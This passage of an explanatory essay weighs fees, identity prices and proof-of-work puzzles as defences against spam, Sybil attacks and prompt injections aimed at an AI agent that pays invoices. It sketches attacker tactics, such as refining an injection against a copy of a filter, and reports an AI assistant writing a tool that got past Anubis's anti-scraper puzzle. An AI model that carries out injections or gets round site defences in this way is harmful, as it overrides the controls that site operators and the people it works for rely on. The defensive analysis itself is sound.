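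An attacker who needs only one month would pay $1,001 under the monthly fee, a twelfth of the single fee. Recurring fees are therefore a good defence against attackers who want lasting influence but a poor one against those who join, attack and leave, as prompt injectors usually do.

### When security is a running cost

Bitcoin has no authority to decide who may take part, so a participant's influence depends on computing power rather than on how many names they use. Participants called miners do calculations to add blocks of transactions to a shared record, and the system pays them for each block. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent transactions and, for example, spend the same coins twice. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) derives the cost of preventing this in three steps.

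Miners join as long as mining is profitable, so their total spending on a block roughly equals the reward *R*. An attacker has to match that spending for the *k* blocks the attack lasts, which costs about *kR*. The system is secure only if that cost is greater than *V*, the gain from an attack, so *R* must be greater than *V*/*k*.

The system has to pay *R* for every block, while an attacker pays only during the attack. The reward has averaged about $250,000 per block in recent years, or $36 million a day. If an attack took a day and could earn $1 billion, the system would have to pay miners more than $1 billion every day to deter it, or $365 billion a year. The payments must grow in proportion to the possible gain, and in some of Budish's scenarios they exceed the world's economic output. Even these payments may not be enough, because a successful attacker also collects the miners' rewards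 and under ideal conditions recovers the whole cost of the attack.

Budish compares this with a bank that relies entirely on guards at the door. An ordinary bank needs only a few guards because it can call a police force that protects many banks, and because the threat of prison deters far more robberies than the courts have to try. Bitcoin instead has the same number of guards in front of every transaction, large or small.

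A fee per message has the same weakness. To deter the earlier targeted attack, worth $50 per message, the firm would have to charge every stranger $50 per message. If all 1,000 honest senders stayed, they would pay $50,000 a month to prevent five attacks with a combined expected loss of $250. This is better than in Bitcoin's case because the firm receives the money and could spend it on something useful.

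Budish also writes that the deterrent can be 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger, for the same running cost, if an attack causes the attacker to lose valuable equipment or savings. A sender's reputation could serve this purpose if it took years to build and a single abuse destroyed it. But a newcomer has no reputation to lose, and the law is little threat to a sender whom nobody can identify.

### What an identity costs in practice

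Many platforms require a phone number for each account, and vendors sell the use of one. They run racks of SIM cards, receive the platform's code by text and pass it to the buyer. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks this market. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. A script collects prices and stock for over 500 platforms in almost every country, and the index weights each price by the number of verifications for sale.

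According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia in the year to July 2025, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Average prices also varied by platform, from $0.08 for Meta and Shopify to $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

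These prices are for each attempt to verify an account, and an attempt can fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 26 cents per attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 at the lower rate and 29 cents at the higher one. Many platforms now block virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

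Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) averaged the prices of ready-made fake accounts across three markets in late 2025 for *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, an update from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. An account cost 0.8 euro cents on Instagram, 1.3 on X, 8.6 on Facebook, 11.6 on Bluesky and 71.5 on the Russian network VKontakte. Account prices had risen on every platform since 2024. The lowest price for a text-message verification rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram but fell for X and VKontakte.

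The same researchers bought fake likes, comments, shares and views, identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them, and checked five weeks later which accounts still existed. Platforms had removed 50.4% on average, up from 13% in 2024. X removed 82%, while TikTok removed only 4%. Buyers have to keep paying to replace removed accounts. If X also removes 82% of bought accounts, a buyer who wants 100 to last five weeks would need about 556, and would pay roughly €7 instead of €1.30, which is still very little.

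Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret higher prices partly as a sign that a platform works harder to block fake accounts. VKontakte fits this explanation, with the highest price and a removal rate of 96%, but X's accounts are among the cheapest despite frequent removals. Perhaps X catches fake accounts after they become active and does less to stop people from opening them.

An AI agent may not need a phone number to get an inbox. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduces a letter from an agent called Tenner. By its own account, Tenner had a server, $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It set up a working email identity without a domain, a card or a phone, and mail servers accepted six of its seven messages. A task market for agents accepted, as identification, a cryptographic key that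 Tenner had generated 30 seconds earlier. But the only task that paid out quickly enough had a pot of $10.50 and required a stake of $13.27, which Tenner couldn't afford.

This is one anecdote, and the agent is the only witness. A second agent, whose letter Schneier published with the first, had to send its email through a relay because most providers refused mail from its own server. Free identities evidently don't always get messages delivered. Tenner also ran into captchas, blocks on its internet address and a forum that deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old. The stake stopped a sender with less than $5 but would not have stopped a thief with $20. Friedman and Resnick's model likewise predicts that a charge shuts out poor participants without deterring wealthy cheats.

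### Ratings that new wallets can't inflate

Agents also need to choose whom to buy from. Many pay for data and software services through x402, a standard that adds small cryptocurrency payments to web requests. Anyone can list a service, so buyers look at ratings. One type of public registry accepts reviews without proof of purchase. *AgentValve* cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues on three blockchains, where between 59% and 91% of reviewers appeared to belong to coordinated campaigns. A single top score was enough to raise the median agent's rating above 90 out of 100, and submitting it cost between $0.0027 and $0.055.

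Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, propose TraceRank, a ranking that ignores payers with no reputation. It treats each payment as an endorsement, weighted by its size, its age and the payer's reputation. Some wallets start with a reputation from outside sources, such as a trading record, and the rest start with zero. In their example, 10,000 new wallets pay a spam service $1 each, while 50 established traders pay a background-check service a total of $5,000. The spam service receives more payments and more money, but its TraceRank score is zero and would stay zero if another million new wallets paid it.

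TraceRank has no reported test results yet. Payments from wallets with no reputation seem to lower a service's score, because the score depends on the weighted average reputation of its payers. If the 50 traders each paid $100, a competitor could halve the background-check service's score by sending it $1 from each of about 333 new wallets. TraceRank also needs somebody to assign the starting reputations, so it again relies on an authority to decide who counts.

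*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the buyer's own history instead of starting scores. A new service gets a good rating if customers who share other services with the buyer have paid it. An attacker can move money among fake wallets for little more than transaction fees, but to influence this rating, the fake customers have to spend real money at services the attacker doesn't control.

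The researchers tested the idea on 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. Their best version ranked the buyer's actual next service first for 23.6% of buyers, against 3.7% for a ranking by popularity. Manipulating it cost an attacker 20% of what the targeted buyers spent, compared with 0.9% for manipulating a standard method that counts shared customers. Unlike Bitcoin's defence, this one adds nothing to honest buyers' expenses, because it relies on payments they make anyway.

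Still, the amounts are small. The average buyer in the data spent about $37 over the five months, and 20% of that is about $7.50. That may discourage someone who wants to sell a few more one-cent data requests, but it won't discourage a thief who hopes the buyer's agent will visit a malicious service with $1,000 in its wallet.

### Attacks that need only one identity

Fake reviews, rigged votes and the abuse of free quotas all require many identities. Pogorelec (2026), in *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown*, also links fake accounts to testing stolen payment cards and to bonus fraud, in which one person collects many sign-up rewards. Raising the price of an identity makes all of these more expensive, but an injection may need only one message from one identity.

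How well a price on identities protects an agent depends on how often injections succeed. Suppose each identity costs 26 cents and comes with ten free messages. An attacker who buys one identity has about a 1% chance of at least one successful injection if one attempt in 1,000 works, and about a 65% chance if one in ten works.

| Attack | Identities needed on average | Gain needed to cover their cost |
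|---|---|---|
| Outvoting 1,000 honest reviewers | 1,001 | $260 |
| Injection that works once in 1,000 attempts | about 100 | $26 |
| Injection that works once in 10 attempts | 1.5 | $0.40 |

For the attacker with $50,000 to gain and a one in a thousand chance per message, the break-even fee was $50 per message. With ten free messages per identity, each identity would have to cost about $500 to make the attack unprofitable, which is more than twice the starting price of a synthetic identity on the dark web. Replacing the fee with a quota therefore doesn't make deterrence any cheaper for honest senders, and it makes it ten times as expensive for those who write only once.

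Charging for identities does restrain an attacker who fails often and gets caught. If the firm blocks an address after one suspicious message, the attacker needs a new identity after each detected attempt, and the $500 falls to $50. The firm could also hold messages from new addresses for a week, or switch off its agent's payment tools while the agent reads them. These rules are most useful against injections that need many attempts.

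Sender fees and quotas do nothing about indirect injections, which arrive without a sender's identity. An attacker can also take over an identity that a firm already trusts. If someone steals the password to a printing company's mailbox and sends a false invoice from it, the invoice comes from a correspondent with years of good behaviour, who pays no fee and faces no quota.

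## Hashcash and email postage tested against email data

Some computers are much faster than others, which is a problem for attaching a puzzle to every email, just as it is for using puzzles against Sybil attacks. In 2004 the security researchers Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton used figures on spam prices, hijacked computers and ordinary customers' email to calculate how hard such a puzzle would have to be and how many honest senders it would stop.

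### How a computational stamp works

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, begin by complaining that one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They considered charging money for email, but worried that people might use it too little if a note to a friend cost about as much as a postage stamp. They proposed that the sender's computer do a moderately hard calculation instead.

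The recipient must be able to check the result quickly, and solving many puzzles must not reduce the computation needed for each one. Dwork and Naor warn against puzzles that require finding a set of numbers that add up to a given total. Some preparation makes every later puzzle of this type take much less computation, so a spammer would do less work per message than someone who sends only one.

Their simplest example uses square roots. Given a prime number *p* of about 300 digits and a number *x*, the sender has to find a number *y* whose square leaves the remainder *x* when divided by *p*. The known methods need about log *p* multiplications, roughly a thousand here, while checking an answer needs only one.

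The number *x* comes from a hash function, which turns text of any length into a fixed-length number that looks random and changes completely if a single letter changes. The sender's computer hashes the message, the time and the recipient's address together to get *x*, solves the puzzle for *x* and sends the answer with the message. The recipient's mail program repeats the hash, checks the answer and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is too far from the present. Because the hash includes the address, an answer computed for one recipient doesn't work for another.

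The 1992 proposal also included monetary fees. Some pricing functions have a secret shortcut that reduces the computation needed, and a central authority would hold it. A company with a legitimate mass mailing would pay the authority a fee to stamp its messages using the shortcut, and the authority could pass the money on to the recipients.

Adam Back invented hashcash in 1997 without knowing of this work, and it needs no authority. The sender's computer takes the recipient's address and the date, adds a number, and hashes the string (Back, 2002, *Hashcash*). It keeps changing the number until the hash begins with *w* zeros in binary. Each try succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2ʷ, so finding a stamp whose hash begins with 20 zeros takes about a million tries on average, and each additional zero doubles the work. Nobody knows a faster way than trial and error. The recipient checks the stamp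 with a single hash.

The recipient also keeps a list of used stamps so that nobody can reuse one, and can delete old entries by date. A hashcash stamp is valid for one delivery to one address regardless of the message's wording, whereas Dwork and Naor's answer depends on it. An attacker who refines an injection by sending versions of it to the inbox therefore needs a new stamp for every attempt, as the break-even calculation assumes.

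However, Back points out that a determined attacker could spend a year computing stamps that are all valid on the same day and then flood the recipient. Including something unpredictable in the hash, such as the week's winning lottery numbers, would limit this. A server that can reply to the sender before accepting a message can also set its own puzzle and make it harder when traffic is heavy. This protects the server's capacity, but sending a single harmful message on a quiet day would take almost no computation.

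### How hard the puzzle has to be

*"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) first estimates how many stamps an honest sender needs. In mid-2004, people sent about 72 billion emails a day, of which 65% were spam. The remaining 25 billion came from about 260 million computers, or roughly 100 per computer. About 40% of legitimate email came from mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton exempted from stamps. The average computer would therefore have to stamp about 60 messages a day.

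They calculate how long a puzzle would have to take to make spamming unattractive. A $500 computer that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, electricity adds 25 cents, and the internet connection adds up to another 25. A spammer who wants to earn $100 a day from 100 such computers needs a dollar of profit from each, so each has to bring in $2 a day. Some spammers charged advertisers only 0.005 cents per message in 2004. At that price, a computer has to send 40,000 messages a day to bring in $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that takes 2.2 seconds would be enough.

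But spammers could raise their prices, and they had previously charged up to 0.1 cents per message. About 0.003% of recipients bought what the spam advertised, so an advertiser paying that price would spend $33.33 on each sale. Some could afford it, since a mortgage lead was worth $50, a mobile phone sale about $85, and one fake medicine sold for $59.95 and cost $2.50 to make. At 0.1 cents per message, a computer earns its $2 a day from 2,000 messages, so the puzzle has to take 43.2 seconds.

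Laurie and Clayton acknowledge that even a 43-second puzzle would not stop the most profitable spam. With a success rate *p* of 0.003% and a gain *V* of $85, a message advertising mobile phones is worth 0.26 cents to the advertiser. Spammers who could charge that much would need to send only 784 messages a day, so the puzzle would have to take about 110 seconds to stop them.

Spammers can also use hijacked computers instead of buying their own. In early 2004, the MyDoom virus infected one in 85 customers of a large British internet provider. The same rate across the internet would have meant three million machines. A hijacked computer can solve puzzles in the background without its owner noticing. If it only makes stamps for other machines to use, recipients can't report it, because it sends no spam itself.

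The cost of a puzzle will hardly deter a spammer who pays for neither hardware nor electricity, but the puzzle still limits how many messages each machine can send. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million machines and aimed to limit spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email, or 250 million messages a day. To meet that target, each machine can send at most 250 messages a day, so the puzzle has to take 346 seconds, or almost six minutes.

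This result depends heavily on the number of hijacked machines, which was not well known. With three million, the limit would fall to 83 messages a day and the puzzle would take 17 minutes. With one million and a target of 0.1%, the limit would be 25 messages a day, less than half of what the average legitimate computer sent.

### How many honest senders the puzzle stops

A limit of 2,000 messages a day is 33 times what the average computer sent. But spammers would buy fast machines, while other people use what they have. This advantage is smaller if the puzzles depend on the speed of a computer's memory, which varies less than the speed of its processor. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) describes a puzzle that took only about four times as long on a cheap television set-top box as on a fast workstation. Allowing for this factor of four, average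 senders could send about eight times what they normally send. Laurie and Clayton made no such adjustment for hijacked computers, which are a mixture of fast and slow, and the limit in that case was about four times the average.

They then looked at a weekday's outgoing email from about 50,000 customers of the British provider, excluding spammers and customers with viruses or faulty software. Senders averaged 60 messages; 93.5% sent fewer than that, but a few sent many more.

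| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Limit compared with the average sender | about 8 times, allowing for slow computers | about 4 times |
| Customers stopped, by daily volume | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers stopped, by hourly volume | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are higher because a spammer's computers run day and night, while many people switched theirs on shortly before writing. With a 346-second puzzle, a computer can stamp about ten messages an hour. Some of the customers counted as stopped could have left their computers on and let the messages go out later. But some of those above the daily limits were probably businesses sending messages such as order confirmations, which would have been hard to delay or give up. The data also come from a single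 provider on a single day.

Laurie and Clayton wanted a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest senders need and what spammers can manage, but found a factor of four to eight. They concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email would not work.

The first version of their paper, from May 2004, said that an advertiser paying 0.1 cents per message could break even on a profit of $4.35 per sale. The correct figure was $43.48, so spam was less able to withstand a charge per message than the paper had suggested. In *Reusable hashcash for spam prevention*, Back (2004) welcomed the correction as ten times more favourable to hashcash, and quoted Clayton's remark that the error did not affect the calculation about hijacked machines.

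### Harder puzzles for strangers and suspects

The calculation assumes that every message needs a stamp. Back (2004), in *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis*, objected that much email is between people who already know each other. If senders needed a stamp only for first contact, each stamp could require more computation. If one message in ten goes to a new correspondent, the average computer needs six stamps a day. A limit of 250 is then about 40 times the average need, compared with four times when every message needs a stamp.

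Back saw two difficulties. First, the recipient has to do something, such as reply, before the sender can skip the proof-of-work. Otherwise a spammer could do the work once and then send any number of messages. Second, an online shop writes mostly to new customers, so it would save little work. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that the paper had tested only the pure scheme and that the alternatives might well change the result but would add many complications.

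Back also doubted that a charge would end spam. Advertisers pay far more to print and post paper junk mail, and people still receive plenty of it. Back expected spam to continue but become more targeted, because it would be worthwhile for senders to buy data about recipients. The firm with the invoice agent would then receive fewer advertisements for office chairs but perhaps more messages written specifically for it.

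Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, proposed adjusting the puzzle to the sender's reputation. In their model, a new sender's puzzle takes about 346 seconds. It gets easier with each acceptable message and takes 50 seconds after the first 50 messages. If a filter flags a message as spam, the puzzle gets harder again, and a second flagged message puts the sender on a blacklist. Liu and Camp took their figures from the first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper, which had an average of 75 messages a day, an economic limit of 1,750 and a puzzle of 50 seconds. The figure of 346 seconds, for hijacked machines, is the same in both versions.

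Liu and Camp calculate that, over a week, a sender with one flagged message would spend an average of 317 seconds per message, while an ordinary sender would spend 13 seconds. The 13-second figure is probably a mistake, because their formula never gives a puzzle shorter than 50 seconds.

In the simpler model in *When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006), a sender normally solves a 10-second puzzle for each message. The puzzle takes 350 seconds for each of the sender's first 14 messages and each of the 14 that follow any flagged message. The filter catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. In the simulations, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders spent 52. Most of the 52 seconds came from the filter's mistakes, since each false alarm raised the puzzle time to 350 seconds for the sender's next 14 messages.

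In both models, the puzzle is hard for spammers only because something else has already identified them. Deleting everything flagged by a filter that catches 99% of spam would cut the 47 billion spam messages a day in 2004 to 470 million, without any puzzle. That is 1.9% of the volume of legitimate email, close to Laurie and Clayton's target of 1%.

Adding a puzzle to a filter can make the filter's mistakes less harmful to honest senders. *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* (Gardner-Stephen, 2007) suggests demanding an hour of computation, but only for messages that a filter suspects. An honest sender whose message looks like spam can then still get it delivered. With a filter that is right 99.9% of the time, honest senders would spend an average of 3.6 seconds of computation per message, and a spammer's computer could send only 24 messages a day. Ten million hijacked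 computers could then send 240 million spam messages a day, which is about Laurie and Clayton's target. The paper mistakenly gives this total as 24 million.

This scheme has a drawback for an AI agent. The filter has to read a message before setting the charge, so a sender can learn whether the message was flagged without meeting the charge. An attacker could rewrite an injection until the filter no longer flags it. Gardner-Stephen would temporarily block machines that repeatedly decline the charge, but an attacker with a copy of the filter can test rewrites on that copy instead. Any injection that the filter fails to recognise gets in without a charge.

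Spammers can also get around reputations. Levine writes in *Another try at proof-of-work e-postage* (2006) that spammers already switched to newly hijacked machines when a blacklist caught the old ones, and probably had many more in reserve. They could look up which machines had good reputations and send from those. The owners would then lose their good reputations and complain to their internet providers, which might be enough to make the scheme fail. Levine also reports a conversation in which Dwork agreed that hijacked machines had made proof of work unusable.

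Reputation helps honest strangers least. In Liu and Camp's simpler model, stamping a new sender's first 14 messages takes 82 minutes in total. A customer who writes to a firm once needs the same 350 seconds of computation as a spammer, because neither has a history.

### Postage in real money

Postage paid in money doesn't depend on the speed of the sender's computer, but somebody has to collect it. In slides for a July 2004 talk on their paper, Laurie and Clayton calculated that charging a cent per legitimate email would total $91 billion a year, and remarked that phone companies would love this. They wrote in the paper that hardly anyone wanted real-money postage except people hoping to earn a handling fee.

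Unlike the electricity spent on puzzles, the $91 billion would not be wasted, because somebody would receive it. If recipients kept the postage, a person who gets about as many messages as they send would roughly break even. If network operators kept it, the same cent would act as a tax on sending messages. Dwork and Naor suggested giving the bulk-mailing fee to recipients, which follows from their aim of deterring junk mail rather than covering the cost of carrying it.

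A card payment typically carries a fixed fee of tens of cents, so a one-cent email stamp was practical only if senders kept accounts and settled many stamps at once. This obstacle has become much smaller for AI agents. The 66 million x402 payments described above averaged about nine cents each.

Mailing lists are a harder problem. A volunteer-run list with 5,000 subscribers and 20 posts a day would owe $1,000 a day at a cent per copy. Laurie and Clayton therefore assumed that someone posting to a list would stamp one copy for the list, and that subscribers would accept everything the list sent them. Dwork and Naor described a similar exemption, in which a researcher who submits a paper to a conference would add the conference to a list of correspondents who can write for free. Exemptions like these let lists keep running, but they also let a spammer who gets a message onto a list reach every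 subscriber for one stamp.

Two companies sold something like postage. IronPort's Bonded Sender programme, which began in 2002, had commercial senders put up a bond and deducted money from it when recipients complained. Laurie and Clayton thought the scheme might help with one-way mailing lists, such as a cinema's weekly programme. Return Path later took over Bonded Sender and turned it into a certification scheme for bulk senders. Goodmail sold stamps to companies for up to about a cent per message, and AOL and Yahoo agreed in 2006 to let stamped messages bypass some of their filters. Consumer groups and charities objected that free email would become second-class, and Goodmail closed in 2011.

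Neither scheme required a stamp from everyone. Their customers were mostly legitimate companies that wanted to get past spam filters, and spammers could keep sending without paying. Back also made hashcash stamps optional at first, with filters counting a stamp in the sender's favour so that they would make fewer mistakes. An optional stamp can help an honest message get through, but it keeps other senders out only if recipients refuse unstamped messages from strangers. Few people could do that without losing messages they wanted, because almost nobody used stamps.

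### Puzzles against AI scrapers

Proof of work came back into use in 2025 as a defence for websites. Companies that collect AI training data, and AI agents that look things up, can request pages faster than a small site can serve them. Anubis, a free program that website operators can install, makes a visitor's browser solve a hashcash-like puzzle before it reaches the site. In the FreeBSD forum thread *What bizarre idiocy has lead to Anubus gatekeeping access to the Wiki?*, a user quotes a notice from Anubis, which says that the extra work is barely noticeable for one visitor but adds up for a mass scraper.

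In *Anubis*, Ormandy (2025) tested this reasoning by estimating what access would cost. At the default setting, a visitor must compute about 65,536 hashes to get access for a week. Ormandy used the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a rough count of the websites that used it. A small virtual machine from Google's free tier computes about two million hashes per second, so it could solve a puzzle for all of these sites in about six minutes. A week's access to all of them would cost almost nothing. Ormandy also found that the server accepted the same solution again the next day, which Back's list of spent stamps would have prevented. The developer fixed this within minutes of the report.

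The weekly pass partly explains this result because, as *Proof-of-Agentness* warns, it lets a scraper solve one puzzle and then load thousands of pages. An estimate in a Hacker News thread with a comment by Symbiote assumes a stricter version, with a one-second puzzle for each of 500,000 pages. Scraping one site would take 138 hours of processor time and cost $2 to $3. Scraping all the Anubis sites would cost about $30,000, which would discourage a hobbyist but not a large AI company.

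Operators can't make the puzzle much harder, because a person is waiting for the page to load. In another Hacker News thread, which includes a comment by hedora, one participant proposed a puzzle equivalent to a charge of two cents per page. Another replied that such a puzzle would take two hours on a server and ten on a phone, and that perhaps a ten-thousandth of that was realistic. That would be about 0.0002 cents per page.

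Browsers are also slow at this work. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, estimates that the default puzzle takes 130 milliseconds in a browser and 1.3 milliseconds in a purpose-built program. That gives scrapers a 100-fold advantage, while Laurie and Clayton had worried about a fourfold one. Zakaria had asked an AI assistant to read a Linux mailing list behind Anubis, and the assistant wrote a tool that solved the puzzles. The puzzles burden people more than scrapers, since people wait a second or more for each new site and can't share their passes. If the world's browsers solve ten million puzzles a day and each takes two seconds of a person's time, people lose about 230 years annually.

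Some operators nevertheless report good results. A participant in the forum discussion *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB* writes that Anubis cut traffic to the Finnish journal platform Journal.fi by 60% to 70%, with no reports of blocked visitors. A likely reason, given in Duke University Libraries' *impact of bots*, is that the puzzle uses JavaScript, which most bots don't run. If so, Anubis stopped the bots because they never ran the puzzle, and the amount of computation it required hardly mattered. This protection lasts until scraper developers adapt. In August 2025, bots that could now pass Anubis badly slowed the code-hosting site Codeberg, according to Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*. Anubis's own notice calls the puzzle a placeholder until better ways of recognising automated browsers are ready.

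A longer puzzle is more plausible when nobody is waiting. *ClawXiv* (Kornai, 2026) proposes an archive for research papers that people write with AI systems. A new paper gets into the index if an existing author vouches for it. Authors who know nobody in the system could instead provide a stamp that takes about one hour of processor time to compute, which Kornai calls negligible for real scholarship and prohibitive for bulk spam. The stamp is planned but not yet built.

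At the prices in the Hacker News threads, an hour of processor time costs one to two cents. At an hour each, stamping ten thousand junk papers would cost $100 to $200, which seems too little to be "prohibitive" for anyone with a reason to flood the archive. Vouching has the weakness that Douceur described, but unlike a stamp, it would at least let the archive trace invented authors back to whoever vouched for them.

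### Stolen computing and harm per message

Requiring computation amounts to charging a very small fee. In Laurie and Clayton's figures, a spammer's computer costs a dollar a day before wages, so the 346-second puzzle that stops up to 13% of honest users costs a spammer who buys hardware 0.4 cents. The targeted attack on the invoice agent had a break-even fee of $50. If an hour of server processor time costs a cent, a puzzle that costs $50 to solve would take a server processor 5,000 hours and a customer's phone, running at a fifth of the speed, almost three years.

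A fee in money can reach $50 without making the sender wait, but an attacker may pay it with someone else's money. Attackers can use stolen card details or a hijacked agent's wallet, much as spammers could use hijacked computers to solve email puzzles. If a thief can buy access to stolen funds for ten cents per dollar, a $1 fee costs the thief ten cents and an honest customer the full dollar. Payment companies can freeze an account or reverse some payments once the victim complains, but nobody can take back a puzzle's solution.

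The email calculations also measure success by the volume of spam. Laurie and Clayton's 1% target would have been a great improvement for people who received more spam than legitimate email. At that rate, a firm whose agent reads 1,000 honest messages a month would also receive ten unwanted ones. Ten advertisements would hardly matter, but ten injections, each with a one in ten chance of success, would hijack the agent once a month on average.

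The limit on volume also does little to slow a targeted attacker. If an injection works once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt requires a 346-second puzzle, the attacker would need about four days on one computer, or about six minutes on 1,000 hijacked ones. Paying for four days of computing instead of hijacking computers would cost about $4, and the attacker in the earlier example expects to gain $50,000.

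## What spam and paid fraud reveal about attackers' margins

Laurie and Clayton used a figure of 0.003% for the share of recipients who buy what spam advertises. In 2008, computer scientists in California intercepted a spammer's messages and found that the share in one campaign was about 1/370 of that. A bulk attacker with such thin margins can't afford even a tiny fee. Fraudsters who buy advertising have much more to spend, and leaked documents from Meta give some idea of how much they will pay for it.

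### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm's master servers passed orders through proxy machines to worker machines, which sent the emails. Any newly infected computer that accepted connections from outside became a proxy, so the researchers could run proxies by infecting computers of their own. They ran eight, and 75,869 workers connected to them during the study.

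The researchers' software changed the links in the spam as the orders passed through it. Links to the online pharmacy that Storm advertised led instead to a copy of the site, which recorded what visitors put in their baskets and showed an error page when they tried to pay. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards to infect more computers. The researchers replaced the virus with a harmless program that reported back when somebody ran it. They sent no spam themselves, and argue that their changes made recipients safer.

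| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Purchases or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Emails per purchase or infection | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. That is 0.0008 cents per email, or $7.86 per million, before the cost of the pills. At a thousandth of a cent per email, fees would have exceeded the campaign's revenue. At one cent, they would have totaled $3.5 million, or $124,000 for each sale of about $100. A one-cent fee would have added between $1,800 and $2,600 to the cost of each computer hijacked by the two postcard campaigns.

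The going rate for sending spam was already too high for this campaign to make a profit. Businesses that sent spam for hire charged just under $80 per million emails, or about 0.008 cents each, so this mailing would have cost more than $25,000. The pharmacy probably also split its revenue with whoever brought in the customers. Kanich and colleagues calculate that, after such a split, the price would have had to be 20 times lower for the sender to break even. They infer that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for their own profit.

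However, a paid inbox would make each message more valuable to its sender, because the agent would read every message that came with a fee. Most of Storm's emails never reached a reader. Mail servers refused three quarters of them, and filters caught most of the rest. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about one pharmacy email in 760. If that rate had been typical, some 455,000 emails would have reached an inbox and earned an average of 0.6 cents each. A one-cent fee would still have been too high for the pharmacy, but it would have been less than twice the revenue per delivered email, compared with more than a thousand times the revenue per email sent. If a firm replaces its spam filter with a small fee, some bulk senders may therefore be able to afford it.

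Filters and blacklists also work better against bulk senders because their volume makes them easier to detect. Of the workers that reported deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist at some point. Those not already listed when they received their orders typically appeared on it an hour and a half later. A targeted attacker who sends five messages may never be detected this way.

These figures come from one botnet in the spring of 2008, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates elsewhere. They counted an attempt to check out as a sale, without knowing whether the card would have worked, and they could not see repeat orders. With only 28 sales, chance alone could have put the count anywhere between about 19 and 40. But even if the true revenue were a hundred times higher, a charge of one cent per email would still have ruined the pharmacy campaign.

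Other bulk senders did far better. Kanich and colleagues mention a spammer who, according to a 2003 newspaper investigation, sold a herbal stimulant to about one recipient in 2,800. A one-cent fee per message would have added $28 to the cost of each sale, which a seller could absorb if the product were expensive enough.

### What spam costs everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spammers and the merchants who hire them took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers alone almost $20 billion. A 2012 Conversable Economist post, also titled *The Economics of Spam* and written by an editor of the journal that published the paper, puts the volume at about 100 billion spam emails a day. Dividing the revenue by the volume gives 0.00055 cents per email, close to Storm's 0.0008. This agreement is weaker evidence than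 two independent estimates would be, because Rao and Reiley based their revenue estimate on studies by computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations.

In the working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) estimate that society loses $100 for every dollar of profit a spammer makes. They calculate that this ratio is three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of car pollution. The imbalance is the best argument for charging bulk senders. Each spam email cost Americans about 0.05 cents on average, so a fee equal to the harm would have been around a hundred times what the spammer earned from the email. At that rate, an honest person who wrote 60 emails a day would have paid three cents a day.

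However, Rao and Reiley caution that many anti-spam proposals ignore how well spammers adapt. Independent spammers with their own online shops had already been replaced by specialised merchants, advertisers and botnet operators.

Rough estimates cited by Kanich and colleagues support Back's comparison with paper junk mail. An advertiser pays between 25 cents and a dollar to produce and deliver one item, and 2.15% of recipients respond. At 25 cents an item, each response costs about $12, which many businesses can afford. Storm got one visit to the pharmacy site for every 33,000 emails. Senders can afford to pay thousands of times Storm's revenue per email if they choose their recipients well and sell something that more of them want.

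### Fraudsters who pay to be seen

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram must agree to pay before anyone sees their ads, so scam advertising is a case where attackers already face a price. In late 2025 Reuters published a series of articles based on internal documents from Meta, which owns both platforms. The articles later won a Pulitzer Prize and appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

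In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in $16 billion that year, or about 10% of its revenue. A narrower group of ads with clear signs of fraud earned it about $7 billion a year, and users saw 15 billion of them a day. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. Stone also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months.

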